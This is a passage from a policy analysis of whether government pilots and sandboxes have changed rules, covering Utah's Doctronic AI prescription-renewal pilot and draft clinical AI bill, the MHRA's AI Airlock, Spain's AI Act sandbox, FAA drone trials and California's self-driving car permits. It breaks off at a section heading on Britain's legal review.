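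Financial sandboxes also had a simpler task than an AI sandbox would. They typically admitted products with a defined use, such as a new way to make payments, in an industry where firms already needed authorisation. If they have rarely produced better rules, doing so is unlikely to be easier in a sandbox for general-purpose assistants.

### Why governments run pilots

Pilot results sometimes have little effect because the government did not start the pilot to learn from it. *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) examined three large English pilots in health and social care, using 31 interviews and more than 50 documents. Health department officials helped choose the cases, and the selection favoured programmes with thorough evaluations. These were therefore promising places to find pilot results being used well.

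One of the three pilots gave people who needed social care a budget to spend on services of their choice. Thirteen local authorities took part, and the evaluators randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to receive a budget or to keep their usual services for six months. In October 2006, within the pilot's first year, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Local staff then had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to the comparison group why they could not have one yet.

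After the announcement, the trial's findings could no longer decide whether the policy went ahead, but they could still affect its content, and officials could learn from them how to carry it out. There was no established method for setting each person's budget, so the local authorities had to develop one during the pilot, which was harder than officials had expected.

The other two pilots suffered from disagreements about their purpose. The Whole System Demonstrators tested equipment that monitors people's health and safety at home, in a randomised trial with more than 6,000 participants. Some local managers had applied because they expected to show others how to use the equipment, and were surprised to be testing whether it worked. Meanwhile, the health department was paying for a network that encouraged the rest of the health service to consider investing in the equipment.

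The third programme funded 29 local partnerships to keep older people out of hospital, with a budget of £60 million (Ettelt and Mays, 2014, *Policy piloting as policy learning*). The department first wanted to learn from a wide variety of projects, but later asked the evaluators to measure the overall impact. By then it was too late to choose comparison groups in advance, so the evaluators had to construct one from a national household survey.

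Bailey summarises the four purposes that Ettelt and her colleagues identified: experimentation (testing a policy), implementation (starting to introduce it), demonstration (showing others that it works) and learning (finding out how to run it). The purposes tend to shift over time, and officials often assume that one pilot can serve them all. But an experiment is worthwhile only if nobody yet knows whether the policy works, and a demonstration assumes that it does. Ettelt and Mays (2019), in *Policy pilots as public sector projects*, add that pilots help central government manage its relations with local bodies.

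*Policy experiments* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015), a companion paper, concludes that officials used the trials mainly to confirm a course they had already chosen and to persuade others of it. The American social scientist Donald Campbell had predicted this in 1969, arguing that politicians commit themselves to a policy before they test it and then cannot risk its failure. American experience since then largely supports his prediction. By 1986, researchers in the United States had run dozens of large social experiments, some with thousands of participants. The experiments on moving people from welfare into work mostly strengthened what policymakers already believed. A trial of health insurance by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, shaped later studies of patient charges but had little effect on national policy.

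A pilot that serves to persuade can still be useful, because a demonstration of a sound policy may win over sceptical doctors or housing officers sooner than a report would. A government can also use a pilot to put off a decision, but in most of the English cases officials moved ahead before the results arrived.

The English cases in this research most resemble an AI pilot in a public service, because they also introduced new tools and procedures into existing organisations under ministers who wanted them to succeed.

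The English findings apply less directly to pilots run by a regulator, which did not choose the technology and so should find it easier to accept a bad result. But a financial regulator that runs a sandbox also has the job of encouraging innovation, and Ahern sees an undeniable tension between that role and the duty to control risk.

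## What have government AI pilots changed in the rules so far?

The AI pilots run by Utah, Britain's medicines regulator and the Spanish government have so far produced more recommendations and draft text than binding rules. Utah has passed one law connected with a trial, but it did so before any findings from the trial were published. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* (2024), the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy encourages companies to develop AI in Utah and studies the technology's risks so that it can recommend laws. These two tasks can conflict when a financial regulator has both. The British and Spanish programmes aim mainly to produce guidance.

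### How Utah turns a study into a law

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy opened in May 2024 under Zach Boyd, a mathematician. It works from a *learning agenda*, a short list of questions on which it believes AI is moving faster than the law. Its *Policy Work* describes how staff study each topic with companies, researchers, lawyers and residents, then take what they learn to legislators.

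The office can also sign a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, a temporary contract in which the state agrees not to enforce particular rules against one company while it tries out a product. Boyd said in KSL's *'Trust in technology'* that such a trial would let the state collect early data and then write sensible permanent policy once the trial ended.

Before 30 November each year, the office must report to a legislative committee on its findings, its agreements and any laws it recommends. Lawmakers therefore receive the results on a regular schedule, much like the yearly tax notice that made it easy for American cities to use what they had tested. Utah has also published its best-known contract and summaries of the data, so outsiders can look for signs that the pilots influenced the law more easily than they could with a confidential exit report under the EU AI Act.

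### Mental health chatbots: a law before the results

The office announced mental health chatbots as its first topic in July 2024 (Axios, *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care*, 2024). People in Utah were already confiding in these programs, which fell outside the rules for therapists. The office surveyed licensed professionals and held panels and focus groups. About 5% of therapists reported that AI had harmed a client.

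In late 2024 the office signed its first mitigation agreement, with ElizaChat. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes the company's product as a mental health app that schools could offer to teenagers. In March 2025 the governor signed H.B. 452, a law on mental health chatbots.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the law applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. Companies may not sell or share health information that identifies a user, and they must clearly disclose any advertising during a conversation. A company gains a legal defence if it keeps proper records and has a written policy on matters such as regular testing and the role of licensed professionals in developing the chatbot.

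The Future of Privacy Forum credits both the office's discussions with interested groups and the ElizaChat agreement with helping to shape the law. The evidence for the discussions is much stronger. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists the ElizaChat agreement as signed but gives no results from it. By then the office had drafted three legislative proposals. One would ban the sale of users' data and restrict advertising, and another would protect developers who followed good practice. Both ideas reappear in H.B. 452, so the office had settled much of the law's content before a trial could have produced results.

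The office may still have learned something from the agreement. To write a contract for a teenagers' chatbot, officials have to decide which safeguards to demand and find out which ones a company can accept. The office's proposal for protecting developers includes similar safeguards, such as human oversight until the product has proved safe, monitoring for bad outcomes and an outside safety audit. But an office could learn this from negotiating a trial even if the trial never started.

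H.B. 452 therefore does not count on the four-step scale as an effect of a pilot's findings, because no findings had appeared when legislators voted. The office's consultation did change the law's content, however. In 2025 the office studied the next topic on the learning agenda, how people can tell whether an image or document is authentic. Its findings helped to inform H.B. 276, a 2026 law on deepfakes and the labelling of digital content. The office mentions no trial in its account of that work. It thus helped to produce one law while a pilot was in progress and another apparently without a pilot, which suggests that its research and its access to legislators mattered more than the ElizaChat trial.

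### The Doctronic prescription pilot

Utah's best-known pilot began in January 2026, when the state let an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. The signed contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the procedure. A patient proves their identity online and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent tests and new symptoms. If medical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

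The system may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it can still renew 192 drugs, and the contract's list includes antidepressants and blood thinners. The state promised not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic for these renewals, but patients keep their right to sue.

Physician supervision loosens over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract sets the first phase at 250 patients in total, an average of 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs. By the rule of three, a clean record with 250 patients would be little evidence about rare harms, and almost no evidence about most individual drugs.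 Some accounts, including Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery*, instead describe the first phase as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a far more demanding test.

The gates between phases are also weaker than they look. The contract lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach. Doctronic proposed the safety protocol itself, and the state attached it to the contract. However, the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

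Doctronic must report every month on the number of renewals, the rate of agreement, complaints and any harm it learns of, but it does not have to follow up with patients. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because most outcome measures belonged to later phases.

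### What physicians' agreement can show

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months. The figures below are per 100 requests, based on the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew (72) | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
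| Pass to a physician (28) | Agreed | 19 |
| Pass to a physician (28) | Considered this too cautious | 9 |

The AI and the physicians therefore agreed on about 85 requests in 100. The six renewals they disagreed on matter most, because in a later phase the AI would have sent them to the pharmacy before any physician reviewed them. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, the office describes the risk in the cases of disagreement as generally mild.

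These figures measure whether physicians endorsed a decision, not how patients fared. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the physician would see the same incomplete record and might well agree. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* lists this reliance on physicians' reports as a limitation, along with the small sample. The pilot was still in its first phase, which suggests it had no more than about 250 patients. If they made 250 requests, the 91% rate of agreement on renewals would be based on about 180 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 95%.

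The office makes a better argument in its slides, where it reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the system resembles ordinary practice, but ordinary practice may not be a high standard for renewals. Doctronic itself says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact with the patient. An AI could therefore match them closely and still miss that a drug had stopped working.

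To measure the effect on patients' health, the organisers would have to follow patients for months, count missed doses, side effects and hospital visits, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. This matters because in the Kenyan trial, AI Consult improved clinicians' written decisions without clearly improving patients' recovery. A comparison might also favour Doctronic. If its main benefit is that it prevents people from running out of medicine, that benefit won't show up in a measure of agreement.

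### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April, asking the state to suspend the pilot. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and argued that a renewal is a clinical decision in which someone has to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for new drug interactions. Doctronic's proposal had described the trial as a chance for the state medical board to learn and to craft policy, which makes the board's late involvement harder to defend.

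The state refused. Officials replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase and that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care" (quoted by Hooper Lundy). This answered only part of the objection, because the office had some evidence that the system was safe while physicians checked each renewal but none about what would happen once those checks ended, as the pilot intended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), which houses the office, promised to involve the board more in vetting and overseeing pilots.

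Other critics focused on responsibility. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) quotes Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, asking who would be liable if a renewal caused harm. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, found the contract unclear on liability. She also warned of scope creep, because a company may be able to change its system significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

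The pilot continued despite its critics, but its terms changed. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's existing health records. Later slides for the board listed stronger requirements on records and continuity of care, outside checks of the company's data, revised liability terms and the removal of one drug. The office also formed an advisory group on health care AI that included Mello, and asked the board to help it assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

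These changes apply only to Doctronic, but they count as a kind of regulatory learning because the office sets the conditions under which the company may operate. They seem to have resulted more from outside critics' objections than from the pilot's published data. Several of the changes directly address the critics' complaints, whereas officials interpreted the disagreements in the data as mild and the AI's caution as welcome.

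### The October 2026 expansion

On 5 October 2026 the office announced three more clinical pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI would renew prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness would draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health would issue first-time prescriptions for acne after scoring photographs of the patient's face from five angles. The state limited Nolla Health to a short list of topical drugs.

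Nolla's agreement, unlike Doctronic's, sets a numerical threshold for moving beyond the first phase, in which two physicians review each prescription. Physicians can move to checking cases afterwards only if the AI's prescriptions have matched their decisions at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", a sign that the patient should not receive the drug without a physician's involvement. In the last phase, physicians still review at least 10% of cases. Doctronic's 91% agreement on renewals is below the 95% threshold, but the two tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

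The office may have tightened the gate because of what it learned from Doctronic. The dates fit, but the office had just faced public criticism and might have raised its standards whatever the data showed. The new gate still relies on agreement, so it has the same weakness as a measure of health. A requirement to miss no hard stops is better because it concerns errors that could injure someone, but a small trial may include few patients who should trigger one.

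KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the office also signed agreements with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings, with outside evaluators taking part. These arrangements would make the state less dependent on start-ups' assessments of their own products, though the health systems also want the tools to succeed. An Intermountain executive expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035 and sees AI as part of the solution.

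Critics could cite the expansion as evidence for their fears. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, had warned in June of a "slippery slope" from renewals to diagnostic tests. Within nine months of the first renewal pilot, Utah had approved an AI that assesses a condition and chooses the first treatment. Boyd replies that the condition, acne, is common and comparatively low-risk. The state also approved each step separately, so this was not scope creep in the strict sense.

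### Utah's draft bill

On 24 November 2026 the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law, "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", for the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out its contents. The draft divides clinical AI into three classes:

- An *assistive* system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and a licensed provider decides whether to act.
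- A *directive* system follows an approved protocol and acts first, and a provider checks the action afterwards.
- An *integrated autonomous* system can make a diagnosis, choose a treatment or write a prescription with no "meaningful review" by a provider.

"Meaningful review" means that a licensed provider evaluates each output for the individual patient before it reaches the patient, and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, does not count. A review also fails the test if the output goes ahead unless the clinician intervenes, or if the clinician has too many outputs or too little time to judge them.

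Under the draft, directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only with a mitigation agreement. The later phases of the Doctronic and Nolla pilots rely on the kinds of checking that the draft excludes, so both systems would still need an agreement once physicians stopped approving each case. The draft would therefore make the first phase the general rule and keep the later phases as exceptions. Mitigation agreements are temporary, and Doctronic's contract allows a single extension of up to 12 months. Unless legislators add another route, a company whose pilot succeeded could not gain permanent legal status.

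The draft also addresses the critics' question about liability. It would treat the developer of a system that acts before review, and anyone else with the power to deploy, configure or disable it, as health care providers whom patients could sue for malpractice. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no mitigation agreement could waive this liability.

The list of inadequate reviews is unusually specific and closely matches the oversight that Utah had written into its agreements, which is fairly strong evidence that running the pilots influenced the text. Utah might well have legislated on the subject without running any pilots, though. About 40 states already have laws on how far providers may use AI in clinical care, according to Holland & Knight, and health care AI and liability were both on the office's learning agenda for 2026.

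The measurements had less influence on the draft bill. None of the provisions that Nonalgorithmic describes depends on how often physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI, and the office published the draft while the pilot was still running. Doctronic must submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. If the legislature passes the bill in this form, it would be reasonable to call the result "content changed", though officials seem to have learned mostly from designing the pilots and from the dispute over them. For now, the office calls the draft "not set in stone", and the draft has not changed Utah's statutes on clinical AI.

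### Britain's AI Airlock

The MHRA's AI Airlock tests how well existing medical device rules fit products that contain AI. Those rules are designed for devices that stay the same after approval and have one stated purpose, but AI products often change and lack a single stated purpose. Because the Airlock tests the rules as well as the products, its results should be easier for rule-makers to use than a rate of agreement.

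According to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA*, companies can work with MHRA staff by discussing a hypothetical problem in a workshop, testing a product on real or synthetic data away from patients, or deploying it under continuous oversight. A company can therefore complete the programme without running a staged pilot. The first phase ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four products. Government Transformation's *MHRA selects seven healthcare tools for next phase of 'AI Airlock' testing* reports that this phase identified possible improvements in how regulators check synthetic data, how AI products explain their decisions, and how to deal with "hallucinations", or false statements that a model presents as fact.

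The second phase ran from April 2025 to spring 2026. The MHRA first chose three regulatory problems, then used seven products to study them. Digital Health's *Seven AI tools selected for second phase of MHRA AI Airlock* (2025) mentions tools for taking clinical notes, summarising hospital stays, diagnosing cancer, detecting eye disease and interpreting blood tests.

One problem was how to regulate a product that keeps changing. A manufacturer can describe future updates in a *predetermined change control plan*, so that the regulator can approve them together, and then monitor the product in use. The MHRA also wanted to know how to evaluate an AI product's performance, and how to define and check its intended purpose. The last question is the most relevant to broadly capable AI, because a tool that summarises a hospital stay may also be able to suggest a diagnosis. Whether the tool counts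 as a medical device, and which tests it must pass, depend heavily on which uses its maker includes in the intended purpose.

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the regulator helped to frame the questions and advised on methods, while the companies carried out all the tests and analysed the results themselves. The MHRA then combined their findings in its own report. This arrangement is adequate for finding out where a rule is unclear, because a company that has struggled to apply the rule can describe the difficulty well. It is much weaker for deciding how strict the rule should be, because each company has an interest in the answer.

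Independent evaluators also assessed the programme in both phases, and the MHRA published lessons from each. Such evaluations can improve how the regulator runs its sandbox, but they do not replace independent testing of the seven products.

MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists some of the recommendations from the second phase. Under these recommendations, the regulator would update its guidance on when software counts as a medical device and on how manufacturers state its purpose. It would also write specific guidance on evaluating AI for tests on samples such as blood, and explore ways to govern medical products across the whole health system.

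By June 2026 these were still proposals. The MHRA says in both programme reports that they are not formal guidance. Its first aim for a third phase, which the health department is funding at £1.2 million a year until 2029, is to turn the findings into "clear, actionable regulatory guidance". The findings have also gone to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a group of clinicians, regulators and technology companies that advises the MHRA. MHRA's *AI Airlock* reports that they informed the commission's work, which puts the programme at "findings cited" on the four-step scale.

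It has a good chance of moving higher. The MHRA writes the guidance that fell short in its own sandbox, and it has money and staff to revise it over three years. Adding a paragraph on intended purpose would not need a vote in Parliament. The recommendations are also specific, so anyone can easily check for influence by comparing the next version of the guidance with the problems that the seven companies met.

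### Spain's guides to the AI Act

Spain set up its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and used it to test the Act's planned requirements for high-risk systems. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and Spain admitted its 12 systems only in 2025, so the trial could no longer do much to change those requirements, but it could help companies follow them. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA, published 16 guides that officials and experts had developed as part of the sandbox, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and technical documentation.

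Spain's guides are not binding, and much of their content follows from the Act itself. The pilot would qualify as "content changed" only if someone identified advice that differs because one of the 12 participants ran into a particular difficulty. Without that, the defensible rating is "findings cited", although Spain has at least published practical guidance before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems take effect.

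## Did drone and self-driving car trials produce the rules they were meant to inform?

Most government AI pilots are too recent to have changed much law. Trials of drones and self-driving cars have run for more than a decade, and governments started many of them partly to help write rules. The American drone pilots had little visible influence on the rule they were supposed to inform. In California, visible failures changed the rules for self-driving cars more than companies' routine reports did. Britain's law on self-driving cars came mainly from a legal review.

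### Ten years of American drone trials

In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued Part 107, a rule for drones weighing less than 55 pounds that requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to deliver parcels across a town or inspect a long pipeline therefore needs a waiver or an exemption. The FAA intended to replace these individual permissions with a general rule for flights "beyond visual line of sight", and ran several programmes to prepare for one.

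| Programme | Dates | What it tested | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sites | Flight data since 2015 | Research flights by companies and public bodies | About 15,000 flights at seven sites by 2020 |
| Traffic management pilot | 2017–2020 | Systems for keeping drones apart below 400 feet | Demonstrations |
| Integration Pilot Program | 2017–2020 | Advanced flights led by state, local and tribal governments with companies | More than 21,000 flights by nine participants |
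| BEYOND | 2020–2024, with a second phase until 2029 | Flights beyond the pilot's sight, their benefits and communities' concerns | 70,563 flights in the first phase |

Government auditors criticised how the FAA used the results of all four. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, began with the test sites. In January 2020 it reported in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the FAA had collected data from them for years without a plan for analysing it. FAA officials were also wary of publishing more about the research, partly to protect companies' confidential data. The FAA wrote an analysis plan in September 2020 and improved its website.

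The transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) published two more audits in 2022. DOT OIG (2022) found that the Integration Pilot Program had advanced drone operations, but that poor planning, problems with data requirements and weak coordination between FAA offices had limited its success. Five months later, DOT OIG reported that the FAA had still not decided how to use the results of the traffic management pilot, which had ended almost two years earlier.

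### GAO's six practices for learning lessons

GAO's *Drones* (2023) examined what the FAA did between drone flights and rulemaking. It checked whether the agency followed GAO's six practices for learning from experience, both in its pilot programs and in its reviews of Part 107 waivers.

| Practice | Traffic management and Integration pilots | BEYOND | Waiver reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
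| Analyse it for causes and lessons | Partly | Partly | No |
| Validate each lesson, by checking that it is accurate and where else it applies | Partly | No | No |
| Document the lessons so that others can find them | Partly | Partly | No |
| Share them with people who could use them | Partly | No | No |
| Apply them | No | No | Partly |

The FAA did best at the first practice and worst at the last. Participants in the pilots had written down their own lessons, but these concerned single sites, and the FAA had not worked out what they meant for the whole programme. The final report on the Integration Pilot Program had no headings or labels to identify the lessons. Information in the waiver database was also hard to find. Between the 2019 and 2021 fiscal years, the FAA received 17,098 waiver requests, each describing the risks and how the operator would control them. Officials could not easily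 pick out the complex cases, because the database recorded the need for a full safety assessment only in an unsearchable notes field.

In an especially serious failure, a committee advising the FAA said it could not consider the lessons of the Integration Pilot Program because it had not been given the final report. The FAA had set up the committee of companies, researchers and public bodies in 2021 to recommend what a rule on drone flights beyond the operator's sight should contain. The committee completed its recommendations in March 2022. The program had ended in October 2020, but the FAA did not publish the report until December 2021, a delay that officials blamed on a long review involving people outside the agency.

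GAO also asked for examples of lessons from the three pilots that had influenced completed drone rules, and the FAA could not provide any. Missing records do not prove that the pilots had no influence, but the FAA had every reason to produce an example if it had one. The FAA did document that a 2021 rule on flights over people drew on earlier waivers, but not which lessons the rule used or how. That rule merits "findings cited" on the four-step scale, though the findings came from ordinary casework rather than a pilot.

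The FAA accepted GAO's recommendations and adopted a formal procedure with all six practices in April 2024, but it has only partly carried it out. In March 2026, GAO reported that the FAA was analysing lessons that applicants submitted through a website, but not the data from its own waiver reviews and other current drone work. GAO therefore closed its recommendation to create a process but left open its recommendation to use it.

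### What BEYOND measured

BEYOND was supposed to help the FAA move from waivers to a general rule. In an August 2024 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the FAA said it would use participants' reports to inform policy. It asked for monthly flight data, an account of anything that went wrong, and a narrative report twice a year, which it expected to take 80 hours to write.

The inspector general audited the programme in June 2025. According to McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025), participants had by then made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight, but fewer than 763 of them, about 2%, without a visual observer on the ground to watch for other aircraft. A company that has to station observers along every route saves little by flying further, so the industry most needed a rule for flights without them. BEYOND produced very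 little evidence about such flights. Even if all 763 had gone perfectly, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 1 in 250 such flights goes wrong.

Two of the eight participants accounted for 95% of the flights beyond the pilot's sight, so the data mostly described conditions in two places. Participants met only one of the programme's six operational targets. Half said the targets did not suit their plans, and all blamed technical problems and the lack of a working traffic management system.

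The records were also unreliable. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that the FAA's data listed an observer for one operator's flights, although the operator told the auditors that there had been none. The figure of 763 could therefore be too low. The FAA had not combined flight data from its programmes and offices, and the auditors concluded that it was not using comprehensive data to inform its rules.

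The FAA had also stopped collecting data on social and economic benefits and on community engagement, although both were among BEYOND's stated aims. Its rule-writing team had decided it no longer needed the benefits data. The FAA's limited legal powers may also have been part of the reason. Seven of the nine community representatives GAO interviewed for its 2023 audit named privacy as a main concern, but the FAA says it has no authority to regulate drones for privacy, so it could not act on those objections even if the pilot recorded them.

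The inspector general made seven recommendations, including a single searchable database of flight data and a new effort on community engagement. The FAA agreed to all seven and planned to carry them out by the end of May 2026, which was too late to inform the proposed rule.

The FAA did get better at granting individual permissions. It approved 26,870 operations beyond the pilot's sight in 2023, up from 1,229 in 2020, and cut the average time to certify a drone delivery company from two and a half years to between six and eight months. In July 2024 it let several companies fly beyond the pilot's sight in the same airspace in North Texas for the first time. The auditors found that the waiver process had improved significantly during BEYOND. Nobody can separate the programme's effect from that of practice alone, but repeated work with the same operators probably taught officials something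 about judging applications. If so, this is regulatory learning, but it stayed with the officials who handled the cases.

### Does the proposed rule draw on the pilots?

Congress ordered the FAA in May 2024 to propose a rule within four months. The agency missed the deadline, and President Trump told it to act in a June 2025 executive order. The FAA published the proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025.

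Under Part 108, drone operators would apply for a permit for smaller and simpler operations or a certificate for riskier ones, instead of seeking a waiver for each kind of flight beyond visual line of sight (FAA, *Privacy Impact Assessment*, 2025). Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet set standards, and the FAA would certify companies that provide traffic management services. Operators would have to report flight hours, malfunctions and emergencies.

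The pilots could have had some influence, given the dates. Robbins (2025), testifying to Congress for the drone industry's trade association, said the FAA sent its draft to the transport department in late July 2024. BEYOND's first phase was due to end that October, so the drafters could have used four years of interim data but not the final results.

The proposal's own text is better evidence. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) includes the traffic management pilot and a later field test of the same technology in its list of frequently used abbreviations, but not the Integration Pilot Program. BEYOND is not an abbreviation, so it would not appear there either way. The official record (FAA, 2025) counts 30 supporting documents, and those it names are letters and notes of meetings with industry groups, tribes and the European regulator.

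The traffic management pilot therefore rates "findings cited". The proposal's whole new part of the regulations for the kind of service the pilot tested might justify a higher rating, but that part would probably exist without the pilot, because Congress had separately ordered the FAA to create a way of approving those services. The audits give no reason to rate the Integration Pilot Program and BEYOND above "findings cited", and some reason to doubt even that rating. The proposal's reporting duties resemble BEYOND's monthly forms, but almost any aviation rule would include something similar.

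Drones must currently give way to crewed aircraft. The most disputed part of the proposal would change this. Under Part 108, as Ray (2026) explains in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft that was not broadcasting its position, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Whether this is safe depends on how well drones and crewed aircraft avoid each other when nobody on the ground is watching. BEYOND produced little evidence on this because someone on the ground was watching during almost all of its recorded flights.

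The proposal drew over a million comments. More than half concerned the right-of-way provisions, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026).

The business aviation association, NBAA (2025), objected that these provisions departed from the precedent of existing exemptions. If experience with those exemptions had shaped the provisions, the two would probably be more similar. However, the association has an interest in keeping priority for its members, and the FAA may have had good reasons to depart from past practice.

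Opponents also supplied some of the data. In *Part 108*, the helicopter association VAI describes asking a small sample of its members how often they fly close to buildings, power lines and similar structures. They reported more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of such structures, including over 25,000 within 50 feet, in areas where the proposal would apply special rules for drones. BEYOND had counted drone flights, but the provision's safety depends just as much on where helicopters fly. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about right of way and about devices that make aircraft electronically visible.

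The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there as the legal deadline of 7 December approached, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Congress and the president had the most influence on whether there would be a rule and when. Public comments may change the final version, but a change to the right-of-way provisions would be evidence that consultation, not the trials, shaped them.

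### California's permits and reports

California's system for testing self-driving cars looks much more like a staged pilot, because companies need a permit from state officials for each stage. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has let companies test on public roads with a safety driver since September 2014. In 2018 it added a permit for testing without a driver and another for deployment, which means use by the public. A second regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

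Companies must report any collision within ten days. Companies that are testing must also report their mileage each year and every "disengagement", when the safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Disengagement figures are hard to interpret because a company that tells its drivers to intervene early will report more of them than a reckless competitor, and a company can lower its rate by testing on quiet roads.

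There is little sign that these reports led the DMV to allow driverless cars. Its first draft of the deployment rules, in December 2015, would have required a licensed driver in every car. Manufacturers objected, and by 2017 the department had dropped the requirement. It had test reports by then, but they all covered cars with a safety driver, so they could not show how a car would perform without one.

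The DMV's reports also did not cover deployed cars that stopped in the road without hitting anything, the problem that caused the most conflict in San Francisco. By August 2023 the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in its way, for example by stopping in front of fire engines. The department asked the Public Utilities Commission to hold back, but on 10 August the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

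### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown its officials video that ended with the first stop, and that the officials had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had meant to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection may have interfered. It also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In November 2024 Cruise admitted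 in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the collision. The next month its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi business.

The suspension shows that a regulator can withdraw permission even after a pilot has become a commercial service. But the DMV relied on Cruise for the facts, and it might have let the cars keep driving if another agency had not told it about the dragging.

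Two later sets of rules reflect these events. A state law passed in 2024 and in force since July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must also run a telephone line for emergency services and obey electronic instructions to keep their cars out of an area. These provisions closely match the fire department's complaints, which is strong evidence that the complaints influenced them.

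The DMV proposed its own revision in April 2025. It would let the department limit the size of a fleet, or where and when it operates, without suspending the permit. In August 2023 the department had only asked Cruise to reduce its fleet, and the new power seems to be a response to that. Companies would also have to report cars that become stuck, and they would report system failures instead of disengagements. After ten years of routine reports, the DMV had learned that it was asking for the wrong information. This counts as "content changed", although it affects what companies measure more than how safe a car must be.

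The proposal also sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, a car that covers 50,000 miles without a crash could still crash as often as once every 17,000 miles, whereas American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A company can find common faults in 50,000 miles, but it cannot show that its car is as safe as a human driver.

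### Britain's legal review

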